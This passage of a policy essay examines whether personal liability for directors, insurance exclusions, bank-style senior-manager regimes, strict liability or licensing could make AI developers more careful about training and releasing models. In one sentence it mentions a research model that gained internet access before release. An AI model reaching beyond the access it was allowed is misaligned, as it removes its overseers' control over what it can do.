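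The clause is for directors', professional and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for using or developing AI, for the company's policies on AI, and for breaching any duty in connection with its use, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A frontier developer with this clause would have almost no cover left, since developing AI is most of what it does, while a business such as a bakery would lose only part of its cover.

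Rough Notes' *AI exclusions* names AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the other insurers that have written terms restricting AI claims. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports broad exclusions in directors', employment and crime policies. The data company Verisk has written three standard clauses on generative AI for general liability policies, which compensate people a business injures. Two of the clauses exclude bodily injury and property damage, so they would affect victims more than directors.

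In July 2026 nobody could say how many insurers were using Verisk's clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing them with state regulators and that she expected rapid adoption in most kinds of cover. But she thought that competition might hold some insurers back, because customers dislike broad exclusions, and that others might cover AI for a higher premium. Frontier developers are also rich enough to negotiate their own terms.

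If insurance exclusions did spread to AI developers, directors would have much more to fear, since a Delaware company generally cannot reimburse a settlement in a derivative claim. That might make them more careful, or it might make them leave. Exclusions would also take away insurers' reason to inspect a developer's safety tests and charge more for poor ones, since they would no longer have to price the risk.

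### Founders, rivals and friendlier laws

A director who fears personal liability has limited power at a company whose founders control the votes, as Anthropic's founders normally do for the board seats that its Trust does not fill. If she objects too often, they can replace her. Resigning is probably the safest choice for her personally, but it leaves the decision to people who are less worried.

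Competition also weakens the threat of liability, because directors can argue, as Larkmoor's would, that a rival was about to release a similar model anyway. A liability rule that bound every American developer would make this argument less convincing, because each board could expect its American rivals to be nearly as careful, but the rule would not restrain Chinese developers.

A company can also reincorporate in a state whose law is friendlier to directors, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas. Moving changes the rules on shareholders' claims against directors but does not affect federal securities law, state AI laws or workplace safety prosecutions. But companies do not use every protection available to them. Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) found in *Sticky Charters?* that surprisingly few Delaware companies had adopted the liability protection for senior officers that the state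 has allowed since 2022. Perhaps officers already felt that insurance protected them enough.

The Trans Union ruling alarmed directors across the country, and between 1986 and 2002 all 50 states passed laws limiting outside directors' exposure to lawsuits. Black and colleagues argue in a companion article that whenever directors have faced a real threat of personal liability, market and political pressure has restored their protection. Delaware's 2025 amendments fit that pattern. A judgment that bankrupted the directors of an AI company would probably lead to more protective laws, so the deterrent might last only a few years.

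### What happened in other fields

Those 50 state laws offer a rare test of what outside directors do when the risk of a lawsuit falls, because the states acted at different times and the laws did not change the risk for executives who sat on boards. Basu and Liang, in *Director-Liability-Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism*, found that companies' accounting became less cautious around the time the laws passed. Cautious accounting means recording bad news sooner than good news. Boards of AI companies need a similar habit with test results, so the finding encourages supporters of liability. But accountants have agreed rules for when to record a loss, while AI developers agree much less on when a test result should stop a release.

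Evidence from state laws that make derivative claims harder to bring is less reliable. Adhikari, Agrawal and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that insiders' trades became more profitable after states adopted these laws, which suggests that lawsuits had been deterring abuse. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found that the same laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative claims between 1996 and 2015. If the laws did not reduce lawsuits, something else must have changed insiders' behaviour. Insider trading is also a poor model for the reckless release of an AI system, because a director may sincerely believe the release is good for everyone.

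Some research on clauses that limit directors' liability suggests that directors who feel safe from lawsuits take fewer risks, settling for low-risk strategies that suit themselves. For an AI company, that would be an argument against personal liability, since exposing directors to lawsuits could make them less cautious. This effect probably matters less where founders push hard for growth.

The closest parallel to an AI safety duty is Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks, which took effect in March 2016. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Under the regime, each senior manager needs regulators' approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, and regulators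 can penalise them personally if they do not.

The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime favourably in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), in which 94% of the senior managers who responded said behaviour in the industry had improved. The authority advised caution about this result because banks were answering a survey from their own regulator. In a separate survey of bank staff, the share who believed senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk (Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*).

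All of this evidence is opinion, and none of it measures how much risk the banks took. Better behaviour could also have other causes, including tighter rules on bonuses and the memory of the crisis. Four years after the launch, regulators had sanctioned only one person, according to Law Gazette's *The low down*. The authority's review found that managers' early nervousness had faded as they got used to the rules. Senior people in the industry interviewed for Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) disagreed on whether the lack of cases meant the regime was failing or preventing trouble.

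Australia copied the idea for its banks. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations and found that the change made executives feel more accountable and work more diligently. This evidence again comes from people describing their own workplaces.

Bank regimes make clear whose job each risk is, and that feature should transfer best to AI. At Star, no outside director had to know about Suncity's gaming room. But banks also have a supervisor that meets them regularly and long records of how loans go bad. AI developers have neither, so it would be harder for their managers to know what "reasonable steps" are, and for a regulator to show that the managers had not taken them.

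Studies of pollution measure what companies did, not what managers said. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that after a high-profile environmental lawsuit, other companies in the industry released fewer chemicals than a control group. Profits suffered at the companies that cut the most. Disclosure can have a similar effect. Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2013, and Benedikt Downar and four co-authors found that those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to comparable European ones.

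These are the most encouraging results, but the liability and the reporting duty fell on companies, not directors. Chemicals and carbon are also easy to count, and a company can reduce them a little every year. The chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic is an estimate, so a board could report a lower figure without making anything safer.

### Side effects

If directors are liable for warnings they ignored, managers may stop writing warnings down, but the bank regimes suggest that defensive reporting is more common. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016), a law firm's report on the British regime, described staff passing concerns upwards to protect themselves and managers hiring their own lawyers. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees also complained of a "cover your back" mentality, while others praised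 the clearer records of how managers reached decisions.

A bank manager keeps records because a regulator may ask for them and because they are the best evidence that the manager took reasonable steps. In Delaware, minutes of a serious discussion protect directors, but the 2025 amendments gave managers a reason to discuss a bad test result by phone or email and put a blander account in the board papers.

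Too many warnings can be nearly as bad. A safety team that reports every anomaly to protect itself makes the important one harder to notice, and a judge may later see only routine reporting, as in the 2026 Boeing case.

The most common complaint about the bank regimes is paperwork. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports that managers in the Australian research most often mentioned the work of documenting their reasonable steps. At an AI developer, people who could be running tests would spend time on such records instead. Some of that work would be worthwhile, since writing a safety case forces people to state what they are relying on. But a director who wants protection needs records that look thorough, whether or not the model is safe.

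The fear that good people will refuse to serve has mostly proved exaggerated in banking. Just before the British rules took effect, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior jobs or playing down their importance. Hickman and Brener expected lasting damage to recruitment and were surprised to find little, although some interviewees said non-executive candidates in particular could be put off. The Australian researchers also found little evidence of such damage.

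AI boards might be more vulnerable to losing good directors over personal liability, because they need a much scarcer kind of director. A retired bank executive can afford a lawyer and has many peers who could take the seat. A machine-learning professor has less money, would be held to a higher standard than other directors under English law because of her expertise, and can advise the company as a consultant without taking on a director's liability. If she declines and a celebrity investor takes the seat, the board will understand the company's test results less well than it would have with her.

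### Does anything else reach the decision to train or release?

Personal liability has the most effect on decisions that the board makes or hears about. For AI companies, these are usually decisions to release a model, provided the company brings releases to the board. Liability has less effect on training decisions, because managers start most training runs and shareholders see little of them. Yet a model can be dangerous before release, as OpenAI found when a research model gained internet access.

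| | Decision to train | Decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' personal liability | Rarely, unless the board approves training or receives a warning | Yes, if the board votes or receives a warning |
| Strict liability for the company | Only if the model could do damage before release | Yes, up to what the company can pay |
| Licensing | Yes, if a licence is needed before training | Yes |
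| Named accountable executive | Yes, if training is among the executive's duties | Yes |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, lists strict liability among the proposals for AI that remain theoretical. Victims would not have to prove what anyone knew, which matters because AI can cause harm that no human intended or foresaw. Petrin suggests that company law may eventually move in the same direction, holding the company accountable and giving managers' personal fault only a marginal role.

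Strict liability would make Larkmoor take full account of the hospital deaths before releasing its model. It would not help with the $10 trillion disaster, because the damage would cost far more than the company could pay. Exclusions that insurers are writing into general liability policies further reduce the amount smaller developers could pay.

Licensing works without the threat of a lawsuit because a company has to persuade a regulator before it acts. The size of the company's assets and its directors' willingness to take risks therefore matter much less. The outcome depends instead on the regulator, which would have to judge models that their own developers do not fully understand, and would come under pressure to approve them quickly. Companies would also try to define their work as something that needs no licence, much as models trained below California's computing threshold now fall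 outside its framework rules.

Of the options, a duty on a named executive has been tried the most in practice. The British regulator says its supervisors increasingly ask a bank which senior manager is responsible for fixing a particular risk. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications for senior roles. It had never formally rejected one, but firms withdrew 98, some perhaps after learning that they were likely to fail. An AI regulator could likewise ask who decides whether a training run may start, and remove that person's approval if they ignored the company's own limits. Anthropic's policy already names the people who decide, but gives no outside authority the power to disqualify them.

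A named executive would also have a duty to find out, so the defence that worked for Star's outside directors would be much harder to use. Responsibility would be less diffuse, since one person cannot blame the other eight members of a board.

In April 2026 regulators relaxed some of Britain's rules to cut costs, while keeping the principle that senior leaders are accountable (FCA, 2026). A bill would also let firms simply notify regulators of some senior appointments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Banks could not easily escape the regime by moving their British customers to another country. But an AI developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity, so a government that made a named executive accountable would have to apply the duty to selling the model in its territory as well as to building it there.
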